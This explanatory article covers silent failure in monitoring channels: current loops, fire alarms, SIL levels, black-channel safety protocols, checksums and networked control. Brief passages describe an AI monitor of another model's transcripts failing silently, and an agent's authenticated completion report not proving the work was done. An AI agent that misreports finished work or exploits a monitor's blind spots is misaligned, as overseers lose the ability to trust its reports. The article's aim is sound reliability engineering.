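# Reliability of monitoring and status channels in networked control and AI systems

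## What a monitoring channel is and why silence is ambiguous

A monitoring channel carries information about the condition of a machine or process to a person or controller somewhere else. Chemical plants, power grids, railways, fire alarms, driverless cars with remote supervisors, and software agents that report on their own work all depend on such channels. The fuller term, "status channel", means the whole path, including the wire, from the source of the information to the person or controller that must act on it.

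An empty alarm list on a control room screen may mean that the plant is fine. It may also mean that a cable has come loose, or that the program that generates alarms has stalled and the screen still shows whatever it last received. The list alone doesn't show which of these is true. Operators at an Ohio utility had a screen like this before the North American blackout of August 2003. A status channel that fails without producing any sign of its failure has failed silently, and the receiver assumes that all is well.

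An empty alarm list is weaker evidence of safety when the channel is more likely to be dead. Suppose that on a given night a reactor has a 1% chance of overheating, that the alarm channel has a 10% chance of being dead whatever the reactor does, and that a working channel never misses a problem or raises a false alarm. On 99% of nights, the list is empty because nothing is wrong. On 0.1% of nights, it is empty because a dead channel has hidden an overheating reactor. Given an empty list, the chance of overheating is therefore 0.1 in 99.1, or about 0.1%. This is roughly a tenfold reduction in risk, and the factor of ten is one divided by the chance that the channel is dead. If the channel is certainly dead, an empty list provides no evidence about the reactor. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, since the reactor and the channel may not fail independently (a fire can burn through the cable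 that should report it).

### Control signals, status signals and alarms

A control signal is a command to equipment, such as an order to open a valve. A status signal reports a condition, such as an open valve, a temperature of 300 °C or a low battery. An alarm is a status signal that calls for a response, usually soon and from a person. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a guide for engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts alarms and data as control signals whenever an operation needs them to start, stop or continue. That is reasonable for a guide about what a process does when any of these signals disappears, but keeping them separate is more useful here.

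A more important distinction for silent failure is between signals about the thing being watched and signals about the watching equipment. *A Guide to Fire Alarm Basics*, from NFPA, the US association that writes the fire-alarm code, uses "alarm" for an immediate threat such as smoke, "supervisory" for a wrong state in other equipment the panel watches, such as a closed sprinkler valve, and "trouble" for a fault in the alarm system itself. Process plants have similar terms for their instruments. Recommendation NE 107 from NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has four status signals, which Endress+Hauser's *NAMUR NE 107* lists as failure, function check, out of specification and maintenance required. Nobody should act on a temperature reading while it is marked "function check".

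### The path of one alarm

Suppose the reactor has a temperature sensor with a range of 0 to 400 °C and an alarm limit of 350 °C. The sensor is the source. A transmitter next to it encodes the temperature as an electric current, and a pair of wires carries the current to the control system. The control system can be up to a kilometre away, according to *Functional Safety of 4/20mA Networks* (2021), an explainer by the chip maker Analog Devices. An input card in the control system passes the current through a 250-ohm resistor to get a voltage and converts the voltage into a number. The alarm logic compares the number with 350. If the number is higher, a line appears on a display, and a person reads it, works out what it means, and shuts off the steam.

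Any of these links can fail silently. The sensor can slip out of its pocket and measure the air in the room, the converter can freeze, or someone can mistype the limit as 3500. The display can also stop refreshing, leaving the operator with stale data, which is a value that people or programs keep using after it has stopped updating. The computer that draws the screen may still be running normally, so engineers distinguish liveness (the process is running) from progress (its work is advancing).

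HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, treats an operator who must respond to an alarm as a component of the safety system. For planning purposes, it assumes that the operator of a well-designed system has a 0.1 probability of failing to take the correct action. Exceptional care with alarm management, instructions and training might reduce that to 0.01, but HSE accepts no lower figure. Operator failure therefore limits how much better electronics can improve the overall reliability. If the equipment fails 1% of the time and the operator independently fails 10% of the time, the alarm goes unanswered 10.9% of the time. Making the equipment ten times more reliable reduces that to 10.1%.

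### A zero that is not zero

The simplest way to encode the reactor's temperature is to let 0 mA stand for 0 °C and 20 mA for 400 °C, and instrument makers have built loops like this. But a broken wire also carries 0 mA, so nobody can distinguish a true reading at the bottom of the scale from a failure. Shepard (2025), in *What's the difference between live zero and dead zero?*, calls this a dead zero.

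The LANL guide gives the example of a controller that heats a process and a transmitter that sends it a stronger signal when the temperature is higher. If the signal is lost, the controller treats its absence as a low temperature and adds heat, while the high-temperature alarm stays silent because its input is also low. This is worse than having no measurement, since the lost signal causes the controller to push the process toward danger.

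The usual remedy is the 4 to 20 mA current loop, in which the bottom of the scale travels as 4 mA. If *x* is the reading as a fraction of the range, the current in milliamperes is

I = 4 + 16*x*

so the reactor at 300 °C, three quarters of the way up, gives 16 mA, and at the alarm limit it gives 18 mA. Now cut the wire. The current drops to 0 mA, and the formula run backwards gives *x* = −0.25, or −100 °C, on an instrument whose scale starts at zero. No healthy transmitter produces that. Engineers call the 4 mA a live zero, because even the lowest reading takes a working transmitter and an unbroken wire.

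Another NAMUR recommendation, NE 43, sets the boundary between "slightly below zero" and "broken". The table combines the limits from the 2003 edition, as given in Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information*, with Analog Devices' account of the narrow bands between them. The last column shows the value the reactor's formula would give for each current.

| Current | Meaning under NE 43 | Decoded as a temperature |
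|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.6 mA | Failure | −100 to −10 °C |
| 3.6 to 3.8 mA | Room for diagnostic data | −10 to −5 °C |
| 3.8 to 20.5 mA | Valid measurement | −5 to 412.5 °C |
| 20.5 to 21 mA | Room for diagnostic data | 412.5 to 425 °C |
| 21 mA and above | Failure | 425 °C and above |

A transmitter that finds a fault in its own circuits can signal the fault by pushing its current outside the valid range. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) announced an edition whose main changes are a safety margin for detecting these signals in the control system and rules for how a device behaves during startup.

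This depends on the receiver, because an input card that rounds every negative reading up to zero would turn −100 °C back into 0 °C and lose the information.

The live zero also can't catch some faults, even with a good receiver. In *Functional Safety Doesn't End at the Field Instrument*, Brychta describes a transmitter whose data become corrupted, or whose internal resistor changes value after an electrical disturbance. The current is wrong but still between 4 and 20 mA, so the receiver accepts it. If the reactor is at 380 °C and the loop carries 14 mA, the screen shows 250 °C and no alarm. LANL describes a related problem with slow decay. A low-signal detector catches an abrupt loss, but when the signal fades gradually, the controller keeps adding heat to compensate and nothing looks abnormal. Both sources recommend a second measurement, LANL through a separate alarm circuit wired directly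 to the sensor, and Brychta through a second resistor and converter whose result the system compares with the first.

Comparing the readings of two converters can also miss faults. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions built from electronics and software, designers may claim that comparison catches up to 99% of dangerous faults in such a circuit. But Analog Devices describes a loop that stays at 10 mA for ten years. Both converters could be stuck at 10 mA without anyone finding out, because their agreement is evidence that they work only if the readings sometimes change. A converter stuck like this is a dangerous undetected failure, a fault that disables a safety function and stays hidden until a test or a real demand exposes it. The broken wire at 0 mA is just as dangerous, but the system detects it.

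### The resistor at the end of a fire-alarm circuit

Fire detectors are supposed to stay silent, possibly for decades, so their silence is especially ambiguous. In the conventional circuit in NFPA's guide, the detectors are open switches across a pair of wires. When a detector senses smoke, its switch closes, the current jumps, and the panel goes into alarm. With nothing else on the line, a healthy circuit would carry no current, and neither would one with a wire cut by a builder's drill.

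Installers close this gap with an inexpensive end-of-line resistor across the far end of the pair, which is a cruder form of the live zero. Honeywell's *71252 End-of-Line Resistor* has a value of 4,700 ohms. If the panel puts 24 volts on the line (an assumed but realistic figure), about 5 mA flows continuously through the resistor. A closed detector raises the current far above 5 mA, which the panel can show as "alarm", and a broken wire drops it to zero, which the panel can show as "trouble". The panel shows "normal" only while the small current flows.

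A short circuit between the wires, by contrast, looks electrically like a closed detector, so this simple circuit produces a false alarm. That is a nuisance, but the fault produces a signal instead of silence.

The position of the resistor matters as much as its presence. Siemens instructs installers of one of its fire modules to put the resistor at the last switch. If it were inside the panel instead, it would keep drawing its 5 mA after someone had cut off every detector in the building, and the "normal" light would stay on. Colombo (2008) wrote in *Limiting Burglars' Options* that the way technicians install these resistors is probably one of the most significant integrity problems for traditional alarm companies.

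Newer panels poll addressable detectors one at a time. Each detector replies with its address and state, so a missing reply points to a fault. Polling is similar to a heartbeat, a message that a system sends at fixed intervals only to show that the sender and the path still work.

A channel that reports its own faults can be inspected less often. Under a draft revision of NFPA 72, the US fire-alarm code, inspectors would check a panel's fuses, lamps and main power supply once a year if another station monitors its alarm, supervisory and trouble signals, and once a week if nobody does.

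### What the machine does with a dead channel

Telling a dead channel from a quiet one does not by itself make a system safe, since a heater, for example, may still be on. Designers therefore pick a safe state, a condition in which the system does no harm, such as a stopped train or a closed fuel valve. A design is fail-safe if a failure, including loss of signal, brings the system to that state. Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) uses a slightly narrower definition, which concerns the loss of "activation energy", such as electric power or compressed air.

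The choice depends on which direction is safe. Where heat is the danger, LANL's guide uses a steam valve that closes when its air supply fails and a refrigerant valve that opens. The same reasoning applies to the signal. A reverse-acting transmitter sends a weaker signal as the temperature rises, so a broken wire registers as extreme heat. The controller then cuts the steam and sounds the high-temperature alarm without any special fault-detection logic. The drawback is an occasional unnecessary shutdown.

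A thermistor is a sensor whose resistance falls as it warms. Although it seems naturally reverse-acting, LANL rejects it as fail-safe because a short circuit reads as hot at the receiver and an open circuit reads as cold.

Some machines have no single safe state. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of AI-driven robots from July 2026, notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load.

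### How rarely may it fail

IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how often it is allowed to fail dangerously. The level applies to the whole function, from sensor through logic to valve. The German software company itemis lists the bands as follows.

| Level | Average chance of failure on demand (function rarely needed) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed often or always) |
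|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. "Rarely needed" means at most one demand a year, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. An emergency shutdown system belongs in the middle column, and a function that runs continuously belongs in the right column. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is about one dangerous failure in eleven years.

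The control room's channel, with its 10% chance of being dead, just misses SIL 1. So does any alarm that relies on HSE's typical operator, however good the equipment. According to Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change*, the standard doesn't prescribe a level for any particular application.

The bands also apply only to random hardware failures, such as a resistor burning out. They don't cover systematic faults, such as an error in the specification or a software bug that stalls an alarm program on a busy afternoon. According to itemis, nobody can meaningfully put a probability on systematic faults. The standard addresses them through requirements on the development process.

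### Where AI comes in

Most of what AI adds to these systems is software, so the faults that the SIL numbers leave out are likely to matter a good deal. AI can be the controller, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale state estimates and communication delay among the faults that can make a robot's action unsafe even though the model's proposal was sound when it was made. Like LANL's heater controller, the learned policy is then responding sensibly to a signal that no longer matches actual conditions.

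AI systems can also be monitored. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, sort the ways AI systems fail into eleven layers. One layer is monitoring itself, and its typical failures are silent failure, undetected drift and alert fatigue. The classification does not include failure rates. Software agents often produce their own status signals by reporting what they have finished.

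A developer can also use one AI model to monitor another by having it read the other's transcripts and alert a person if something looks wrong. The alert queue may then be empty because the monitor read a transcript and misclassified it, an explanation that did not apply to the control room's empty list. The queue may also be empty because the monitor crashed or because its alerts go to an address that nobody reads.

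## How a safety message crosses an unreliable network

A 4 to 20 mA loop has its own pair of wires. A newer plant may send the reactor's temperature over a shared network, through switches and software that also carry camera pictures and maintenance data. Most of these parts were not designed for safety. A switch can store a message and send it twice. A router can corrupt a few bits of a message in its memory and then compute a valid Ethernet checksum for the corrupted message, so the next device on the route detects no error.

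One remedy is to design and certify every part of the network for safety, which engineers call a white channel. Engineers can instead treat the network as a black channel, assuming it could do anything to a message and putting all the safety checks in the devices at the two ends. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets out the rules for this approach in IEC 61784-3. The standard's consolidated edition, *Industrial communication networks* (2024), defines a black channel as a communication system with at least one element that lacks evidence of design or validation under IEC 61508.

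Assessors therefore need to examine only the two ends, and the plant can replace a switch without repeating the safety assessment. The safety argument requires only one network, though a second can keep the plant running when the first fails. The end devices must meet the safety standard, and IEC warns that running a safety protocol on an ordinary device does not turn it into a safety device.

### Eight errors and four countermeasures

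OPC UA is a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial machines from different makers. The OPC Foundation, the industry body that maintains it, also publishes OPC UA Safety, a black-channel protocol that runs on top of OPC UA. The IEC adopted OPC UA Safety as international standard IEC 62541-15 in February 2025.

The protocol has four countermeasures: a monitoring number that changes with every request, a timeout, a set of sender identifiers, and a checksum. The table shows which of them catch each of the eight errors in IEC 61784-3, according to the OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures*. The examples in the middle column are illustrative.

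| Error | Example with the reactor | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | One flipped bit turns 380 °C into 124 °C | Checksum |
| Unintended repetition | A switch resends an old reading of 300 °C | Monitoring number, timeout |
| Incorrect sequence | An older reading arrives after a newer one | Monitoring number |
| Loss | A reading never arrives | Monitoring number, timeout |
| Unacceptable delay | A reading arrives a minute late | Timeout |
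| Insertion | An extra message arrives from an unexpected source | Monitoring number |
| Masquerade | An ordinary message passes for a safety message | Monitoring number, identifiers, checksum |
| Wrong address | The reading comes from the reactor next door | Identifiers |

Corruption, delay and wrong addressing each have a single countermeasure, so a weakness in the checksum, for example, has no backup within the protocol.

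Each sending device is identified by a number that its owner assigns and a 128-bit number that is mostly random. A machine builder can generate a new random number for every machine it ships, so that two identical machines on one network reject each other's readings. The identity field also encodes the sender's SIL and a signature of the data format. A controller set up for SIL 3 will therefore reject data from a SIL 2 device, and one set up to receive a position in inches will reject a position in metric units.

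### One request and one reply

Suppose that a transmitter on the reactor supplies the temperature to a controller that can shut off the steam. The specification calls the transmitter the provider and the controller the consumer. The controller has a watchdog time of 100 ms and runs its checks every 10 ms (both figures are assumptions for the example). A normal cycle goes like this:

1. The controller starts its watchdog timer and sends a request. The request contains the controller's ID and a monitoring number, say 5001, which is one higher than the last.
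2. The transmitter takes the current temperature and builds a reply. It copies 5001 and the controller's ID into the reply, adds its own identifiers and some status flags, and computes a checksum over all of this.
3. The controller waits for a reply whose number differs from the previous one, 5000. It recomputes the checksum from the data it has received and compares the two.
4. If the checksums match, the controller compares the identifiers and the monitoring number with the ones it expects.
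5. If these match too, the controller passes the temperature to its shutdown program. It confirms that the watchdog has not expired in the meantime, restarts it, and sends request 5002.

The temperature itself can take up 1 to 1,500 bytes, and the safety fields add 25.

Requesting every reading takes more messages than having the transmitter send one every 50 ms, but it lets the controller detect a slowly growing delay. If a switch's buffer slowly fills, each unrequested message might wait 1 ms longer than the one before it. The messages would then arrive every 51 ms, and a timer that only measures the gap between them would detect no fault, even though after an hour the temperature on the screen would be 72 seconds old. Slowly increasing latency is one of the examples in IEC 61784-3. With a request and a reply, the controller uses its own timer to measure the whole round trip and rejects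 any reply that took longer than 100 ms, so its clock doesn't need to be synchronised with the transmitter's.

The specification gives a limit for the delay that the link can add before the controller reacts to a real emergency:

response time ≤ 2 × watchdog time + controller cycle time

In the example this is 2 × 100 + 10 = 210 ms. To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose the reactor passes 350 °C just after the transmitter has built its reply to request 5001. That reply contains the old temperature, takes 99 ms to arrive, and passes every check. The controller sends request 5002, and the network loses the reply. The watchdog runs out almost 200 ms after the emergency began, and if it does so just after the controller has looked at it, another 10 ms go by before the controller notices. (How to choose the watchdog time is a separate matter, which depends on the delays of the network.)

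A very short event, such as a tap on an emergency button, can also fall between two requests, so the transmitter may never include it in a reply. The specification therefore requires the sending program to keep presenting such a demand until the monitoring number has changed at least once, or at least twice if the device answers repeated copies of a request with its latest values. If the watchdog time is available to the sending program, it can instead hold the demand for two watchdog periods.

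Only the controller can detect a communication error. The transmitter answers whatever requests reach it and has no safety-rated way to check whether its replies arrived. If both sides need to detect errors, engineers have to set up a second link in the other direction.

### A late packet and a duplicated packet

If a switch holds the reply to request 5001 for 130 ms, the watchdog expires at 100 ms. The controller then gives its shutdown program substitute values in place of the last temperature and raises a flag to show that it has done so. After a timeout, the controller processes only replies that carry the number of its current request. By the time reply 5001 arrives, the current request has a different number, so the controller ignores the reply and the old temperature never reaches the shutdown program.

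If an automatic restart is safe, the system can be set to resume using real temperatures as soon as valid replies return. Otherwise, it keeps using the substitute values until a person acknowledges the fault.

The controller treats a fresh duplicate differently from an old one. If the reply to request 5000 arrives a second time while the controller is waiting for the reply to 5001, it has the same number as the last cycle's reply, so the controller ignores it and keeps waiting. The controller doesn't count this as an error, and if the reply to 5001 arrives in time, the duplicate has no further effect.

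Suppose instead that the duplicate is a copy of reply 4990. Its number differs from 5000, so the controller runs the full checks. The checksum and sender are correct, but the number should be 5001, so the controller discards the message. If the last such error happened at least 6, 60 or 600 minutes ago (depending on the setting), the controller logs the error and sends a new request. It does not restart the watchdog, so the retry must succeed in what remains of the original 100 ms. If the last error was more recent, the controller switches to substitute values, and a person must acknowledge the fault before the controller uses real temperatures again.

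A faulty switch might also repeat reply 5000 forever. The controller ignores every copy, no valid reply arrives, and the watchdog expires. With the current loop that stayed at 10 mA for ten years, a stuck reading looked the same as a steady one. The controller can tell them apart here because the monitoring number changes in every cycle, even if the temperature doesn't.

If the controller began from the same number after every restart, an old message stored in the network could match a new request. The specification therefore has the controller either save its last number or start from a random one. At one request every 10 ms, the 32-bit number repeats after about 16 months.

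### What the protocol leaves to the shutdown program

The substitute values are zeros by default. This works for a signal in which zero means "stop", but not for the reactor's temperature, because a controller like the one in LANL's example would respond to 0 °C by adding heat. Under the specification, a program that needs a different substitute should watch the flag and use its own constant. If the programmer forgets to do this, the controller will still heat the reactor even though the protocol has correctly detected the dead link.

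The program also has to read two other markers. One shows that the sender is in test mode, so its data are suitable for testing but not for controlling a dangerous process. The other is an optional good-or-bad mark on each value, which a transmitter can use to report that its sensor may be unreliable. The checksum protects both markers in transit, but they have no effect unless the program acts on them.

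The protocol itself guards against one kind of false zero, blank memory being read as a valid message. Both ends ignore a message made up entirely of zeros, and the sender replaces a checksum of 0 with 1. A current loop with a live zero has a similar safeguard, since 0 mA is never a valid reading.

### The state machine of Fail Safe over EtherCAT

Fail Safe over EtherCAT (FSoE) is the black-channel protocol for EtherCAT, a fast Ethernet-based network for machinery. According to *Black-channel approach to functional safety*, a Control Engineering article by Robert Trask of the EtherCAT Technology Group, certified products have existed since 2005, and the protocol is suitable for functions up to SIL 3.

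A safety controller and a device, such as a motor drive, can't exchange safety data as soon as they have power. They first have to go through a fixed series of states, which Beckhoff's *EL6900-FB User Manual* describes:

- **Reset:** the two sides initialise the connection, after power-on or after a communication error.
- **Session:** the controller sends a session ID, and the device answers with one of its own.
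- **Connection:** the controller sends a connection ID.
- **Parameter:** the controller sends the safety settings for the link and for the device.
- **Data:** the two sides exchange safety data in repeated cycles.

A communication error in the data state returns the connection to the reset state, and the device goes to its safe state. For a drive, this usually means removing torque from the motor or braking it, depending on the machine. The controller must then rebuild the connection from the start. This takes some time, but the device receives its settings afresh and neither side continues an interrupted exchange. New session IDs presumably also help separate new messages from any still in the network from before the fault.

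Trask describes two routes to the safe state. An error resets the state machine, while lost communication or several bad checksums in a row cause a watchdog to expire, typically after 100 ms. These descriptions overlap, but they probably reflect two layers of checking. Every EtherCAT device checks the Ethernet checksum of each frame that passes through it and invalidates damaged frames. The safety layer then receives nothing new, so only its watchdog can detect the problem. If damage gets past the Ethernet checksum, the safety layer's own checksum can detect it and trigger a reset at once.

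FSoE is thus stricter than OPC UA Safety, which can discard a single bad message and repeat the request. FSoE's stricter rule makes unnecessary stops more likely on a noisy network.

A machine does not have to restart when its connection is restored. EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Introduction* describes a saw that stops when someone interrupts a light curtain. A person has to press RESET to acknowledge the stop and then START to run the saw again.

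### How a checksum misses an error

Both protocols use a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number called the generator, and appends the remainder. The division is done without carries, so each subtraction is an XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ.

In a small example of a cyclic redundancy check, the message is 1101 and the generator is 1011. The generator leaves a three-bit remainder, so the sender appends three zeros to the message. Dividing the result, 1101000, by the generator leaves 001. The sender replaces the three zeros with this remainder and transmits 1101001, which the generator divides exactly. The receiver repeats the division, and any remainder other than zero reveals an error.

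Suppose the network flips the fourth bit, so that 1100001 arrives. The remainder is 011, and the receiver discards the message. But suppose the network flips three bits in the pattern 0001011, which is the generator itself. Then 1100010 arrives, the remainder is zero, and the receiver accepts 1100 in place of 1101. In general, if *E* is the pattern of flipped bits and *G* is the generator, the receiver misses the error exactly when

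*E* is a nonzero multiple of *G*

In the toy version, 15 of the 127 possible error patterns, or roughly one in eight, are multiples of the generator. This is about the rate expected by chance, since a three-bit remainder has eight possible values. A 32-bit remainder has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the chance of missing the error in a thoroughly scrambled message is 2⁻³², or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

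The checksum can perform worse than that when only a few bits are wrong. In a long message, some patterns of a few flipped bits may be multiples of the generator, and on a fairly clean line most errors flip only a few bits. The OPC Foundation therefore evaluated its 32-bit generator numerically for all the message lengths that the protocol allows, and for bit error probabilities up to 0.5. The chance that the checksum misses an error, given that one has occurred, never exceeded 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. At some lengths that the protocol doesn't allow, it was several orders of magnitude higher, so a length limit can be part of a protocol's safety argument.

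### The risk that remains

Converting this probability into a failure rate also requires knowing how often errors occur, which nobody can guarantee for a network whose parts are all untrusted. OPC UA Safety therefore enforces a limit on the error rate. If two detected errors occur closer together than the chosen interval, the controller switches to substitute values and waits for a person. A link that exceeds the limit soon becomes practically unusable, so designers can assume that any link in service stays below it.

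The remaining risk is then a simple product:

undetected errors per hour = errors per hour × 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰

For an interval of 60 minutes, this is 1 × 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table gives all three settings and compares them with the maximum number of dangerous failures per hour that IEC 61508 allows for the whole safety function. The third column matches the specification's published limits.

| Minimum time between errors | Errors per hour | Undetected errors per hour | Highest SIL allowed | Limit for the whole function | Share used by one link |
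|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.4% |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.4% |
| 600 minutes | 0.1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.4% |

At the SIL 3 setting, one link would accept a corrupted message about once in 285,000 years. A manufacturer with 100,000 such links in service, all running at the maximum error rate, could expect this to happen about once every three years. In practice, very few links would run at that rate.

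The link gets such a small share of the allowance because the sensor, the logic and the valve need most of it. EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* gives the link 1%, which for SIL 3 is less than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A signal often crosses two links, one from the sensor to the logic and one from the logic to the valve. Two OPC UA Safety links at the SIL 3 setting add up to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the 1%, but a third would exceed it if the 1% has to cover every link in the function.

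For functions that are rarely needed, the calculated probability of failure depends heavily on the formula. An older edition of the OPC Foundation's specification gave the 6-minute setting an average probability of failure on demand of up to 3.504 × 10⁻⁴. That is 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ multiplied by 87,600 hours, half of a 20-year service life. This formula suits a component that stays broken until someone replaces it, but it makes little sense for a corrupted message, whose effect normally ends when the next message arrives. The newer edition sets the limit at 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, about 350 times lower.

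I would trust these numbers less than their precision suggests.

The calculation assumes that each bit flips independently of its neighbours, but a real fault may damage a long run of bits at once. A 2024 amendment to IEC 61784-3 discusses a broader model for such faults. The calculation also leaves out software bugs in the end devices, and the black channel approach makes those devices responsible for all the safety checks.

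An operator who presses the acknowledge button every few minutes to keep production going allows errors through faster than the formula assumes. The specification requires manufacturers to warn about this in their safety manuals. If a link needs acknowledgment more than once a day at SIL 2 or SIL 3, or more than once a week at SIL 4, someone should check the installation for interference, heavy traffic or poor transmission. Skipping that check is potentially unsafe.

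### Why a checksum doesn't stop forgery

The probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to accidental errors, not to changes made by an attacker, who can choose the error pattern. In the toy version, anyone who wants the receiver to read 1100 can compute the right remainder in seconds, because the generator is public and the calculation uses no secret.

In the full protocol, too, an attacker who can read one exchange and write to the network has everything needed to send the controller a false temperature that passes every check, unless another layer of protection prevents it. The specification publishes the 32-bit generator, each reply contains the sender's identifiers, and the monitoring number goes up by one each time. The provider also makes its last request and reply available for diagnosis.

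IEC says that IEC 61784-3 does not cover security, and refers readers to a separate series, IEC 62443. OPC UA Safety also excludes security, assumes that the underlying mechanisms are secure enough, and calls for a threat analysis of the finished system. Trask writes that a black channel would detect both accidental and intentional tampering with safety data, which is true of clumsy tampering but goes well beyond what these standards claim.

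Cryptographic authentication supplies the missing secret. In the simplest form, the sender and the receiver share a key, and the sender uses it to compute a tag from the message:

tag = MAC(key, message)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output, called a tag, nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and compares it with the one sent. An attacker who guesses a 128-bit tag has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right, whatever the message. Digital signatures do a similar job with a private key for signing and a public key for checking.

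A tag alone doesn't stop replay, since a recording of yesterday's message still has a valid tag. The message also needs a value that changes, such as the monitoring number, and the tag has to cover it. Yesterday's recording then has the wrong number, and an attacker can't correct it without invalidating the tag.

Authentication can't guarantee that a message arrives. An attacker can still cut the cable or flood the network. The watchdog then expires and the plant stops, which may be expensive but makes the failure noticeable. Keys and certificates can also make the channel fail by accident, because a receiver that enforces expiry dates will reject genuine messages once a certificate has expired.

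A message with an authentication tag still needs the safety checksum. The cryptographic software often runs in a device's ordinary network layer, which is part of the black channel, and a memory fault between that layer and the safety program can damage a message after it passes the tag check. Malicious software in the same place could replace the message and compute a new checksum for it. Authentication therefore protects a message only from the point where the sender creates the tag to the point where the receiver checks it.

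### A genuine message with a wrong reading

Suppose the temperature sensor has slipped out of its pocket again. The reactor is at 380 °C, but the transmitter reports the room temperature of 25 °C. The message has the right sequence number, the right sender, a correct checksum and a valid tag, and it arrives on time. The controller accepts it and leaves the steam on.

All of these checks compare the message that arrived with the one the transmitter sent, not with the actual state of the reactor. The good-or-bad mark helps only if the transmitter can detect a problem, and a working sensor in the wrong place produces no fault for it to detect. Similarly, the signature on a software agent's report that it has finished a task doesn't verify that the task is done.

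Saboteurs exploited this gap with the Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, which replayed recorded normal readings while it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. As with the faulty current loop, the remedy is a second measurement, for example from a pressure sensor with its own transmitter. If a reactor's temperature reading is 25 °C but its pressure reading is one normally seen at 380 °C, at least one instrument is wrong, and the controller can shut off the steam before anyone knows which.

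## Late and lost data in a control loop

An accurate reading can do harm if it arrives too late. A safety protocol rejects readings older than its watchdog time, but the controller still has to run the reactor when readings are somewhat late or missing.

Suppose the transmitter sends the reactor's temperature over the shared network every 100 ms. The controller compares it with the target, computes a correction, and sends a command over the same network to the steam valve. The valve changes the temperature, and the next reading shows the result. *A Survey of Recent Results in Networked Control Systems* (Hespanha, Naghshtabrizi and Xu, 2007) describes how such a loop differs from one with dedicated wires. The network can carry only so many packets per second, some packets never arrive, and the delay of the rest varies with how busy the network is. Engineers call this variation jitter.

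Suppose also that the reaction gives off more heat as it gets hotter, so that any deviation from the target grows by a factor of 1.2 per step if nobody corrects it. (A real reactor would be slower, though a balancing robot might not be.) If *x* is the deviation in degrees and *u* is the effect of the valve, then

next *x* = 1.2*x* + *u*

With fresh data, the controller can remove the deviation in one step by setting *u* to −1.2*x*. The table shows the response to a 1 °C disturbance when every reading is one step late, both with this correction and with a gentler one of −0.4*x*.

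| Step | Fresh data, correction 1.2 | One step late, correction 1.2 | One step late, correction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.15 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.67 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.26 | 0.07 |

In the third column, the controller keeps correcting a deviation that has already changed, so the swings grow without limit even though every reading is accurate. The gentler correction tolerates the delay, but it is slower when the data are fresh, leaving 80% of the deviation after each step.

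If the delay is constant, an engineer can check the loop's stability with one calculation. Jitter makes this harder, because a loop may be stable at each of two delays and unstable when it switches between them. One solution is a buffer that holds every packet until the longest possible delay has passed. The delay is then constant, but as Hespanha and colleagues point out, every packet is as late as the slowest one. Another solution is to time-stamp each reading, so that the controller can adjust its correction to the reading's actual delay.

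Resending lost packets, as the internet protocol TCP does, has limited benefit in a control loop because a newer reading is usually available by the time the old one arrives.

A lost packet can be treated as a delay. Suppose a sensor sends a reading every 100 ms, the network takes 20 ms to deliver it, and the controller uses each reading until the next one arrives. The reading in use is then between 20 and 120 ms old. If one packet is lost, the maximum age rises to 220 ms, and each further consecutive loss adds 100 ms. If the channel fails completely, the last reading stays in use and keeps getting older.

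### How many packets may go missing

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how much data a network can lose before an estimate of a system's state becomes useless. A Kalman filter, a standard estimation method, predicts the next state from a model and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. If no measurement arrives, the filter keeps its prediction. The analysis assumes that each packet arrives with the same probability *p*, regardless of whether the others arrived.

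Let *P* be the expected squared error of the prediction, *a* the growth factor per step, and *q* the variance that random disturbances add in each step. After a lost packet,

next *P* = *a*²*P* + *q*

When a packet does arrive, the error falls to a level set mainly by the noise of the sensor, however large the error was before. Only lost packets can therefore make the error grow without limit. They occur with probability 1 − *p*, so the average squared error stays bounded if (1 − *p*)*a*² is less than 1, or

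*p* > 1 − 1/*a*²

For *a* = 1.2, more than about 31% of the packets must arrive, and for *a* = 1.5, more than about 56%. Hespanha and colleagues express the same limit as a maximum loss rate of 1/*a*², which is 69% and 44% respectively.

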